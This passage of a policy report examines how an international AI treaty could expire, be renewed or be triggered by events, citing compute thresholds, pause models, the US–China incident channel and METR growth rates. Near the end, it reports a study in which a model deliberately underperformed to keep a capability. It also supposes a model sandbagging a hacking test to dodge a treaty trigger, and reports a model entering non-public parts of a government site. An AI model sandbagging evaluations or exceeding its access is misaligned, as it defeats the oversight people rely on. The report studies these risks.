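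The text is also unclear about ordinary updates. Article XIV lets the technical body change definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that a new threshold stands unless one of the two governments objects. But under Article III the Director-General only "proposes" changes, and decisions the council initiates need consensus. If one government is distracted by an election or a trade dispute and does not answer, the new threshold applies on the first reading but not on the second. Negotiators would have to specify what happens when a government does not answer, since this is common.

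MIRI's draft handles deadlock better for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP than for smaller ones. In that range, inspectors from both countries must approve each run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. If the two governments cannot agree about a new technique, it stays off the list. Delay is therefore safe, though it could also keep out harmless improvements. Below 10²² FLOP there is no inspection and no list, so developers may use a new technique while the governments disagree about it.

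Negotiators could apply the same principle to the thresholds by agreeing in advance that they fall by a fixed proportion each year unless both governments vote to stop them. The governments would consent once, on joining, and the limits would keep tightening on schedule even if they later deadlocked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act has no such formula. The proportion would be a guess, and if it were too high, the limits would block harmless research until both governments agreed to stop the reductions. A schedule would also miss sudden jumps like the transformer. The only quick response to those would still be an emergency cut that expires after thirty days.

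## The case for an agreement that expires unless renewed

The emergency cuts in MIRI's drafts lapse after thirty days unless the council confirms them. Under a sunset clause, a whole agreement lapses unless the parties renew it. Supporters think this would attract governments that would never sign a permanent treaty. It would also make governments review limits they might otherwise leave unchanged for decades.

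### Why an end date makes signing easier

A government that joins an AI agreement can't know whether the limits will prevent a catastrophe or only delay new medicines and help a rival. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that states may refuse to commit at all if they expect circumstances to change what they gain. A fixed term insures them against a bad bargain because they know when it will end. Koremenos tested this on a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that fixed terms are more common where uncertainty is greater.

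States are sometimes unsure how an agreement will divide the benefits. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) models states that learn this only from experience. The less they know at the start, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which had an end date, set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose capacity was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that the fight over quotas would have been intractable without an end date. The United States, which joined to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, would probably have stayed out of a permanent agreement. Later agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and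 Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983.

A permanent halt to AI development would keep American models ahead of Chinese ones. A Chinese government that expects to catch up has little reason to agree to that, but it might agree to a five-year halt.

An end date may also let governments promise more. Some treaties have no end date because they require little, and Koremenos suggests that the fixed-term coffee agreements required more of their members than the permanent convention against racial discrimination does. The Council of Europe's AI convention fits this pattern because it has no expiry date and no numerical limits.

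Her evidence is more reassuring about trade than about dangerous technology. Prices may fall when coffee quotas lapse, but governments can negotiate new quotas. If an AI agreement lapsed and a company built an uncontrollable superintelligence before governments replaced it, they might not get another chance to negotiate.

The other argument for a sunset clause is that it forces a decision. Under a permanent treaty, a threshold that no longer covers dangerous models, or that now blocks harmless ones, stays in force until enough governments agree to change it. With a sunset clause, the agreement lapses if governments do nothing, so ministers and parliaments have to find time for it. They could still vote to renew an outdated threshold.

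### Finke's five-year term

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines in detail how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China agree to cap the compute used to train a model, much as MIRI proposes. Some states outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI, though far less easily. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so governments keep their word mainly because cheating would damage their reputation.

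Governments can relax such a cap by raising it in steps, and a high enough cap would in effect end the agreement. Finke looked for precedents in older treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies a goal whose achievement would end the treaty. They mostly set out what happens when a state wants to leave early.

Finke therefore rates seven possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the risks have fallen, even if companies try to meet it without making AI safer. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a government keeps a plausible way out should its view of AI change. It has precedent if similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

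| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
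| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to check and has the best record, but it rates low on accuracy because reaching a date doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care more about the other three criteria, and a simple expiry date would look better to them. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement, and Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table.

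Only progress in preparedness rates high on accuracy. It covers safety research and society's readiness for effects such as cyberattacks and job losses, but it is hard to measure. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had used the first test as its condition, governments would have raised the cap for a system whose protection failed within a week of public testing.

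The absence of accidents is easier to observe, but under strict limits it is weak evidence about what would happen without those limits. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke proposes a temporary agreement that would allow time to write a better one. The proposal borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties promised mainly to do research and agreed on binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI moves too fast to begin without limits, so Finke would apply the cap from the first day and leave the conditions for relaxing it until later. A new organisation would have five years to draft those conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two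 years or end it.

The cap could therefore expire only in the first phase. If the parties accepted the conditions, it would presumably stay until developers and governments had satisfied them, so any government that wants to end the cap has a reason to reject every draft. The agreement would have 33 parties if it included China and all 32 NATO members. If acceptance had to be unanimous, a single refusal could end the cap in year five, or in year seven after an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead. This would prevent a small state from blocking the others, but the group would surely include the United States and China, and either might still refuse.

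### Leaving before the term ends

Finke would also let a signatory withdraw early because of extraordinary events. The NPT has such a clause, and so did the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. The clause gives states a way out because each judges for itself whether events justify leaving. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states.

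Letting each state judge its own grounds for withdrawal also causes disputes. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and many states still don't accept it.

Without an expiry clause, a government that wanted to leave would have to rely on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 54 lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all consent. Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely such change is that a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. Researchers have already described that scenario, so a government might struggle to argue that nobody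 foresaw it. That is a good reason to write the exit into the agreement.

Finke bases the notice period on the same scenario. Suppose an outside state, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of the cap before that state can overtake them. Finke assumes the cap roughly equals what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of about a gigawatt is twelve months, but one company has already finished a frontier facility in around four. Finke uses the faster figure and recommends four months' notice.

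The calculation allows no time for detection. If an outsider began construction on 1 March and a signatory detected it and gave notice on 1 May, the notice period would end on 1 September, two months after the outsider could have finished. Finke also warns that construction times may shorten. Governments that could monitor chips worldwide, however, would have early warning of a rival's project and could accept a longer period.

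Finke's four-month notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author compared. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that earlier scholars had argued that long notice periods encourage states to join, because members need not fear that others will suddenly leave to gain an advantage. Although Finke's agreement would run for five years, a signatory would have a firm promise from its rivals for only four months at a time. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outside state could realistically develop frontier AI.

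Scher and colleagues accept the same grounds for leaving but would make leaving slow and difficult, because they worry that a withdrawal would set off a race. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Finke's agreement makes leaving easy so that signatories can respond to an outsider, whereas MIRI's relies on the remaining members to stop the outsider, by force if necessary.

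### What happens as the date approaches

Finke concedes that under any fixed time limit, AI developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its final years preparing. A cap on training runs does not stop a company from building data centres, buying chips, collecting data or improving its algorithms. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict those activities too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

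The size of the resulting jump depends on how fast compute grows while the agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models the economics of an AI pause, assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, or grows about a thousandfold in five years. An agreement would probably slow that growth, since chips would be worth less to companies that couldn't use them for large training runs. Even so, the day after expiry, a company could start a far larger run than anyone had attempted before the agreement. Raising the cap in steps would avoid this, but if the agreement simply lapsed, the whole cap would end at once.

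The other weakness is that the expiry date is known in advance. Companies, investors and governments that oppose the limits can save their money and arguments for the renewal decision and coordinate their lobbying around it. Supporters can prepare for the same date, but if renewal requires unanimity, they would have to persuade every government, while opponents would need to persuade only one.

Gan's model gives a reason to keep the term short. Two countries pause frontier development when one is six months behind. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later the lagging country secretly resumes work, the less time it needs to catch up. It would need twelve months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. As this warning time shrinks, each country must pay for more intensive monitoring to deter the other. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds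 the benefit of cooperating after about nineteen months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start.

A nearby end date discourages cheating because the leader will soon resume development. At month nineteen, a cheat would need about seven months to catch up. If the pause had less than seven months left, the leader would resume before the cheat caught up. On these figures, a pause of about two years might hold for its full length, though the model leaves out what a cheat gains by only narrowing the gap. Finke's five years would need much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards.

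In Gan's simulation, longer pauses remove more danger. A race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 27% after both countries pause for twelve months and 7% after they pause for twenty-four. These figures assume that the first country to reach AI better than top human experts can then end the danger everywhere. If both countries carry on to that level, the twenty-four-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. All the percentages come from a pessimistic scenario that Gan offers as an illustration. The useful result is that the safest pause may be longer than rivals can sustain.

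Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit known for its forecasts of AI progress, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. Under the group's plan, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan thinks a five-year pause on those terms would need better safeguards than the basic example includes.

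### Keeping the limits until AI is safe

Opponents of a sunset clause would tie the end of the limits to evidence instead of a date. The best-known version is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) and has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

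*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) cites the institute's own poll, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, said that the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. On this view, developers would have to prove that their systems are safe, much as a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

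Scher and colleagues present MIRI's draft as an example of how governments could implement such a prohibition. Their agreement has unlimited duration. Possible conditions for ending the halt include a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people intend, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues would also want a globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

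MIRI's researchers accept that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough, because nobody knows how hard the safety problems are. Governments can shorten a long halt if the problems turn out to be easy, but extending a short one means reaching a new agreement under pressure, when companies have already prepared to restart. This argument is strong if a mistake would be irreversible, as the researchers believe. It is much weaker if a lapse would mainly lead to a few more harmful but manageable products.

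It is hard to decide when the conditions have been satisfied. The signatories of the October statement did not specify who would measure scientific consensus or which countries' publics would have to agree. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to consent to a fundamental change, so either could keep the halt in place even after most researchers thought it unnecessary. Finke considers giving the decision to a council of experts but expects governments to resist, since they may weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or tolerate more risk. As Koremenos argues about permanent commitments, a government that foresees being trapped may never join.

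### Who has to act

Much of the disagreement comes down to the choice of default.

| | Limits end by default | Limits stay by default |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Finke's first five years | MIRI's draft |
| Who must act | Governments that want to keep the limits | Governments that want to relax or end them |
| Who gains from delay | Governments and companies that want to resume development | Governments that want the halt to last, and developers whose methods have outgrown an old threshold |

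A government can make an agreement lapse without openly arguing for dangerous AI. It can ask for more time to study the draft conditions, or link its consent to a trade dispute, until the date passes. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, has already expired. When limits stay in force by default, the same tactics prolong the halt. They also prolong any outdated numbers in it, so a permanent agreement can become stricter than necessary in some respects and too loose in others.

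Governments could choose a different default for each part of an agreement. The UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran, for instance, made sanctions return after a complaint unless the council voted to keep them lifted. An AI agreement could have a permanent ban on superintelligence and a compute threshold that expires every few years. If the parties failed to agree on a new threshold, a lower one set in the original agreement would apply. A government that wanted looser limits would then have to negotiate, though one that expected to want this later might refuse to sign.

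## The case for meetings triggered by events

The fourth view is that parties to an AI agreement should meet when a major development occurs, whatever the date. Governments choose a fixed term or review date before anyone knows what developers will invent. Suppose the parties meet every three years and hold a review in March 2028. If a company discovered a training method as important as the transformer that May, the next review would be almost three years away. If it had made the discovery in February, the parties could have discussed it a month later.

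A meeting about one event also has a narrower agenda. Delegates at an NPT review discuss the whole treaty, so a dispute over Zaporizhzhia could block agreement on everything else. A meeting called over one AI model would have one main question, although governments could still raise other disputes.

Event triggers are less reliable than fixed dates because a developer can hide an event and governments can argue about whether it happened. Much therefore depends on the trigger's design, which has to specify what counts as an event, who may act on it, how much notice the parties get and which rules apply until they decide.

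### What counts as an event

Governments would find it easiest to justify a meeting to their publics after an incident, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital network or a model copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control. Deciding which incidents are serious enough to trigger a meeting is harder. The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's binding rules on outbreaks, handle a similar problem with four questions: whether an event has a serious effect on public health, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. An AI treaty could ask whether a system acted outside its permissions, whether the harm crossed a border, whether the developer could still shut the system down and whether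 other models could do the same.

An incident trigger works only after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable for fraud or a brief power cut, but not for a loss of control over a superintelligence, which some people think could be permanent the first time it happens. They would prefer a trigger based on capability, such as a test showing that a model can break into well-defended networks before anyone has used it to do so. The test could also measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate.

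A trigger based on the size of a training run is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips, and it gives a warning before the model is finished. But it goes out of date like any compute threshold, and if it is set too low, the parties will be meeting constantly. Foreign ministers could not hold a session on each of the dozens of models expected to pass the EU's threshold.

The fourth possible event is that a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. Finke's exit clause addresses this case, but the parties could meet first and try to bring the outsider in or restrict its supply of chips. Most of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies, which dislike sharing it. Meetings called for this reason also tend to loosen the limits, so a government that regrets signing has a reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress.

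### From the alarm to a decision

If any single party can call a session, nobody can block it, but a government could call one every month to hold up a rival's product or learn about its models. Many treaties therefore require support from a third of the parties, and collecting it takes time. Under the UN climate convention, one party may ask for an extraordinary session, and the others have up to six months to support the request. A one-third threshold makes little sense in an agreement that gives all the power to the United States and China, where either country would have to be able to call a session alone.

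A technical body could call the session instead. It would see the test results first and would have no company to protect. Governments might accept such a body more readily than one that sets their limits, since a meeting commits them to nothing. They would probably still worry that the body would call too many meetings, so they could let a large majority of parties cancel one.

The notice period has to be long enough for delegates to get instructions and for someone to check the evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a special session within 30 days of a valid request. For AI, even 30 days may be too long, because a company can release a model to millions of users in an afternoon. Negotiators could provide for two meetings, with technical experts meeting by video within three days and ministers meeting within 30.

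If the developer carries on during those thirty days, it may have released the model by the time ministers arrive. A temporary freeze would prevent this. It could cover just the model that triggered the meeting, or every similar training run. Under a narrow freeze, the developer could still use its chips for other work. But a freeze would mean that rivals, rather than the developer, gain from delay. A rival government could trigger a meeting and then keep asking for more evidence to prolong the freeze. An end date would limit this abuse, but a reluctant government could then wait for the freeze to expire, as it can with MIRI's emergency cuts.

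A freeze of this kind changes the rules without a vote. Triggers that only call a meeting leave every limit unchanged until the parties agree on something new, which they may never do. Automatic triggers, like the return of sanctions under the UN resolution on Iran, apply a consequence that governments accepted in advance.

Automatic consequences suit events that negotiators can define in advance and measure, such as a model reaching a set test score. They work badly for surprises. If developers found a way to train powerful models on ordinary home computers, a rule that halved the compute threshold would not help, and the parties would need to meet to decide on a response. A treaty could use both, with an automatic freeze that lasts a few weeks and a meeting that decides what follows. Governments will word the automatic part much more carefully, because a mistake there could stop a company's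 work before anyone has discussed it.

### Capability triggers in company policies

Companies adopted capability triggers before governments did. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to its models' capabilities, and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Holden Karnofsky, writing that year for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called such promises "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must already have protections that stop people from using it that way.

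In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had passed the relevant threshold for help with weapons. It had not established that the model had done so. A treaty could adopt the same rule, so that an unclear result counts as a trigger and the developer has to show that its model is below the threshold. The drawback of a company policy is that the company decides whether the trigger has been met and can rewrite the policy.

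Proposals for states are less detailed. In September 2024 an international group of AI scientists meeting in Venice recommended that national safety authorities agree on incident reporting, tripwires and emergency plans. A year later, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. No binding agreement of this kind exists. The AI Futures Project's plan calls for a pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts, which is a clearer capability trigger, but somebody would still have to decide which tests show that level.

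### The US–China incident channel

The closest thing to an event trigger between governments is an arrangement that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made in Washington in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their negotiators had discussed AI at trade talks just before the summit. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The American terms, given in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refer to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

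Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the channel in a speech on 10 November as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange their methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

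The public terms omit most of the details a trigger needs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, and this was still unclear in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

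Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models. That lets the government with the most to lose from disclosure decide whether to report, and it assumes that companies tell their governments promptly. An alert would not oblige anyone to meet, and it would not change any limits, since the two countries have agreed on none. Still, a working channel would be useful to a later treaty, because officials would learn whom to call and what the other side considers serious. Negotiators could also use the first few alerts as examples when writing a definition.

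It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the next round was due in November, while the White House wrote "by November". The Korea Times took this to mean the leaders' next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and Bessent said that meeting would advance the dialogue.

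Trump and Xi did meet there on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Guangming Online, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither account mentions the incident channel or a separate session of officials. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the new US–China Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

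The leaders talked for an hour about many subjects, including AI. That may count as the exchange, but if the exchange was supposed to be a working session on testing and alerts, there seems to be no public report of one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Progress there may be limited, since Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

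### A false alarm and a missed alarm

Suppose the United States, China and others agree on a trigger based on hacking. A technical body gives each new model forty simulated company networks to break into without human help. If the model breaks into twenty or more, its developer must stop work on it, and the parties meet within two weeks.

The first model's true success rate is 45%, which is below the line. With only forty networks in the test, though, it has about a 32% chance of succeeding on twenty or more by luck. In this case it does, so the freeze begins and the ministers fly in. They go home after a second round of tests shows that the model is less capable than it seemed. The developer has lost two weeks, and the parties may be slower to believe the next alarm.

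The second model would succeed 55% of the time, so it should trigger a meeting. But it has about a 21% chance of scoring nineteen or less, and in this example it does. Nobody calls a meeting, the developer releases the model, and governments find out what it can do when criminals start using it.

Moving the pass mark reduces one mistake and increases the other.

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm (true rate 45%) | Chance of a missed alarm (true rate 55%) |
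|---|---|---|
| 16 of 40 | 79% | 2% |
| 20 of 40 | 32% | 21% |
| 24 of 40 | 4% | 68% |

The best pass mark depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only brings experts together to repeat the test, false alarms do little harm and sixteen is a sensible mark. If it freezes a company's work, governments will want a mark closer to twenty-four. A treaty could use both, with a repeat test at sixteen and an automatic freeze at twenty-four. A longer test with 400 networks and a pass mark of 200 would reduce the chance of either mistake to below 3%, though building that many realistic networks would be expensive.

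These calculations assume that the model performs as well as it can. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave models arithmetic problems along with documents describing the consequences of their scores. When high scores would lead to deployment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the problems correctly. When a score above 50%, in effect a capability trigger, would lead the developers to remove its arithmetic ability, it answered 34% correctly.

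Suppose the second model recognises the hacking test and deliberately fails a quarter of the break-ins it could manage. Its apparent success rate falls from 55% to about 41%, and its chance of setting off the alarm at twenty break-ins falls from 79% to 17%. A longer test makes this worse, because more tasks reduce the effect of luck but don't correct for deliberate failure. With 400 networks, the alarm would almost never sound. Testers could train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which makes it harder to hide an ability, or compare the model's test results with its performance in ordinary use. Both methods require much deeper access than a developer would normally give foreign inspectors.

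Developers can also weaken a trigger by reporting late. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government had heard about the incident only in September. If such an incident had triggered a treaty meeting on thirty days' notice, the parties would have met in October, about four months after the event.

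A legal deadline for reporting would help. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gave developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the fifteen days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that investigates slowly gains time. A capability trigger could be delayed in a similar way if developers only have to test a model before releasing it, because a company could use the model internally for months before testing it. Negotiators could require a test every three months for any model above a certain size, released or not. That would limit the delay, but the trigger would then depend on a fixed schedule of tests.

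## How fast an AI agreement goes out of date

The longest safe gap between tests, reviews or renewals of an AI agreement depends on how fast AI capability grows, how much growth a limit can withstand before it stops working, and how long governments take to replace that limit. Researchers have carefully measured only the first of these, and much of that work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

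### How METR measures growth

METR expresses an AI system's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. The method starts with people. METR pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. That average is the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task of any length t:

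p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. With a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, an agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

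METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. The horizons have grown by a roughly constant multiple each year, so a doubling time can summarise the trend. In January 2026 METR recalculated the doubling time with a larger set of tasks. Over the whole record since 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. The earlier set of tasks gave the same figure, with an uncertainty range of 162 to 223 days. For models released since 2023 the doubling time was 131 days, with a range of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024 it was 89 days, but that figure is based on fewer models.

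The choice of tasks accounts for some of this. On the old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper even though the models had not changed.

Small differences in doubling time become enormous over a treaty's review interval.

| Time between reviews | Growth if horizons double every 196 days | Growth if they double every 131 days |
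|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Three years | 48-fold | 330-fold |
| Five years | 630-fold | 16,000-fold |

With the uncertainty range included, the 16,000-fold increase over five years could be anywhere from about 2,600-fold to 140,000-fold. In January the longest horizon on METR's new list was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, and 16,000 times that is about 43 years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, since no one can time a person on a 43-year task and the trend may change long before then. But a treaty reviewed every five years would need limits that still made sense after an increase somewhere in that range.

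### From a growth rate to a review interval

To turn a growth rate into a review interval, negotiators first have to decide what factor of growth, k, they can tolerate. If k is 4, a limit works until capability exceeds four times what it was when the parties set the limit. Let D be the doubling time, I the review interval and L the revision lag, all in days.

Suppose the parties set a limit using evidence from day 0 and begin the next review I days later. The new limit applies L days after that, so the old one has to cope with I + L days of growth. During that time capability doubles (I + L)/D times, which multiplies it by 2^((I + L)/D). To stay within the tolerance, the parties need

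2^((I + L)/D) ≤ k

Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives the longest safe interval:

I ≤ D × log₂(k) − L

The term D × log₂(k) is the time capability takes to grow k-fold. For k = 4, that is two doublings, or 262 days at the faster rate. A three-month lag uses up 91 of those days and leaves 171 between reviews.

| Doubling time | Tolerated growth | Longest interval with a three-month lag | Longest interval with a one-year lag |
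|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 4-fold | 301 days | 27 days |
| 196 days | 10-fold | 560 days | 286 days |
| 131 days | 4-fold | 171 days | None |
| 131 days | 10-fold | 344 days | 70 days |

In the third row, no review interval works with a one-year lag. Capability quadruples in 262 days, so a replacement limit would arrive 103 days too late even if the parties began revising the original on the day they adopted it. They would have to shorten the lag, accept more growth or slow the growth itself, because meeting more often would not help.

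The lag is also the part governments can control when they write the treaty. Cutting it from a year to three months adds 274 days to the interval, whatever the values of D and k. Governments cannot negotiate away the uncertainty in D, which is large. With a tenfold tolerance and a one-year lag, METR's range of 107 to 161 days for D leaves anywhere from no interval at all to 170 days.

Negotiators can also use the formula in reverse to work out how much growth a limit must tolerate for a proposed review interval. If the lag is three months and nobody adjusts the limit between reviews, a three-year interval like the one in MIRI's drafts requires a limit that tolerates 66-fold growth at the slower rate and about 530-fold growth at the faster one. For a five-year interval, the figures are about 880-fold and 25,000-fold. It is hard to think of a numerical limit on AI that would still work after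 that much growth.

### The same calculation for a compute threshold

The time horizons of leading models grow because developers use more compute and use it better. A treaty that caps training compute blocks the first cause, so a compute threshold should go out of date more slowly than the table suggests.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which means it halves every 230 days. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, offers a rough comparison. METR notes that by some measures its participants have improved efficiency 700-fold since GPT-2 came out in 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. This similar figure only weakly supports the estimate, because the contest's model trains in under two minutes and is far smaller than any commercial model.

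For a threshold, k is the factor by which the value of a run just under the limit can grow before the limit is too loose.

| Fall in compute needed | Tolerated growth | Longest interval with a three-month lag | Longest interval with a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 4-fold | 370 days | 96 days |
| 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 674 days | 400 days |
| 9-fold a year (hypothetical) | 4-fold | 139 days | None |
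| 9-fold a year (hypothetical) | 10-fold | 292 days | 18 days |

The hypothetical rows show what would happen if efficiency improved twice as fast as before. Two years of threefold gains would then fit into one, making a ninefold gain per year. The threefold estimate predates 2026, when several signs of faster progress appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, the lower rows may now be more accurate than the upper ones.

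Automatic annual cuts to the threshold would allow much longer intervals between reviews. Suppose the limit halves every year while efficiency improves threefold. The value of a run just under the limit then grows only 1.5-fold a year and takes 624 days to double. With a three-month lag, a fourfold tolerance would allow 1,157 days between reviews, a little over three years, and a tenfold tolerance would allow more than five years, so intervals that seemed far too long would become defensible. But if efficiency were improving ninefold, the same schedule would allow only 245 days for a fourfold tolerance. The parties would therefore still have to check the rate of improvement every year, even if they seldom had to vote on the limit.

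The calculation also assumes that the threshold counts all the compute that matters. The two main stages of building a model are pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and the developer rewards success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining compute alone could have allowed o3 on the same terms as GPT-4o.

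### When the measurements run out

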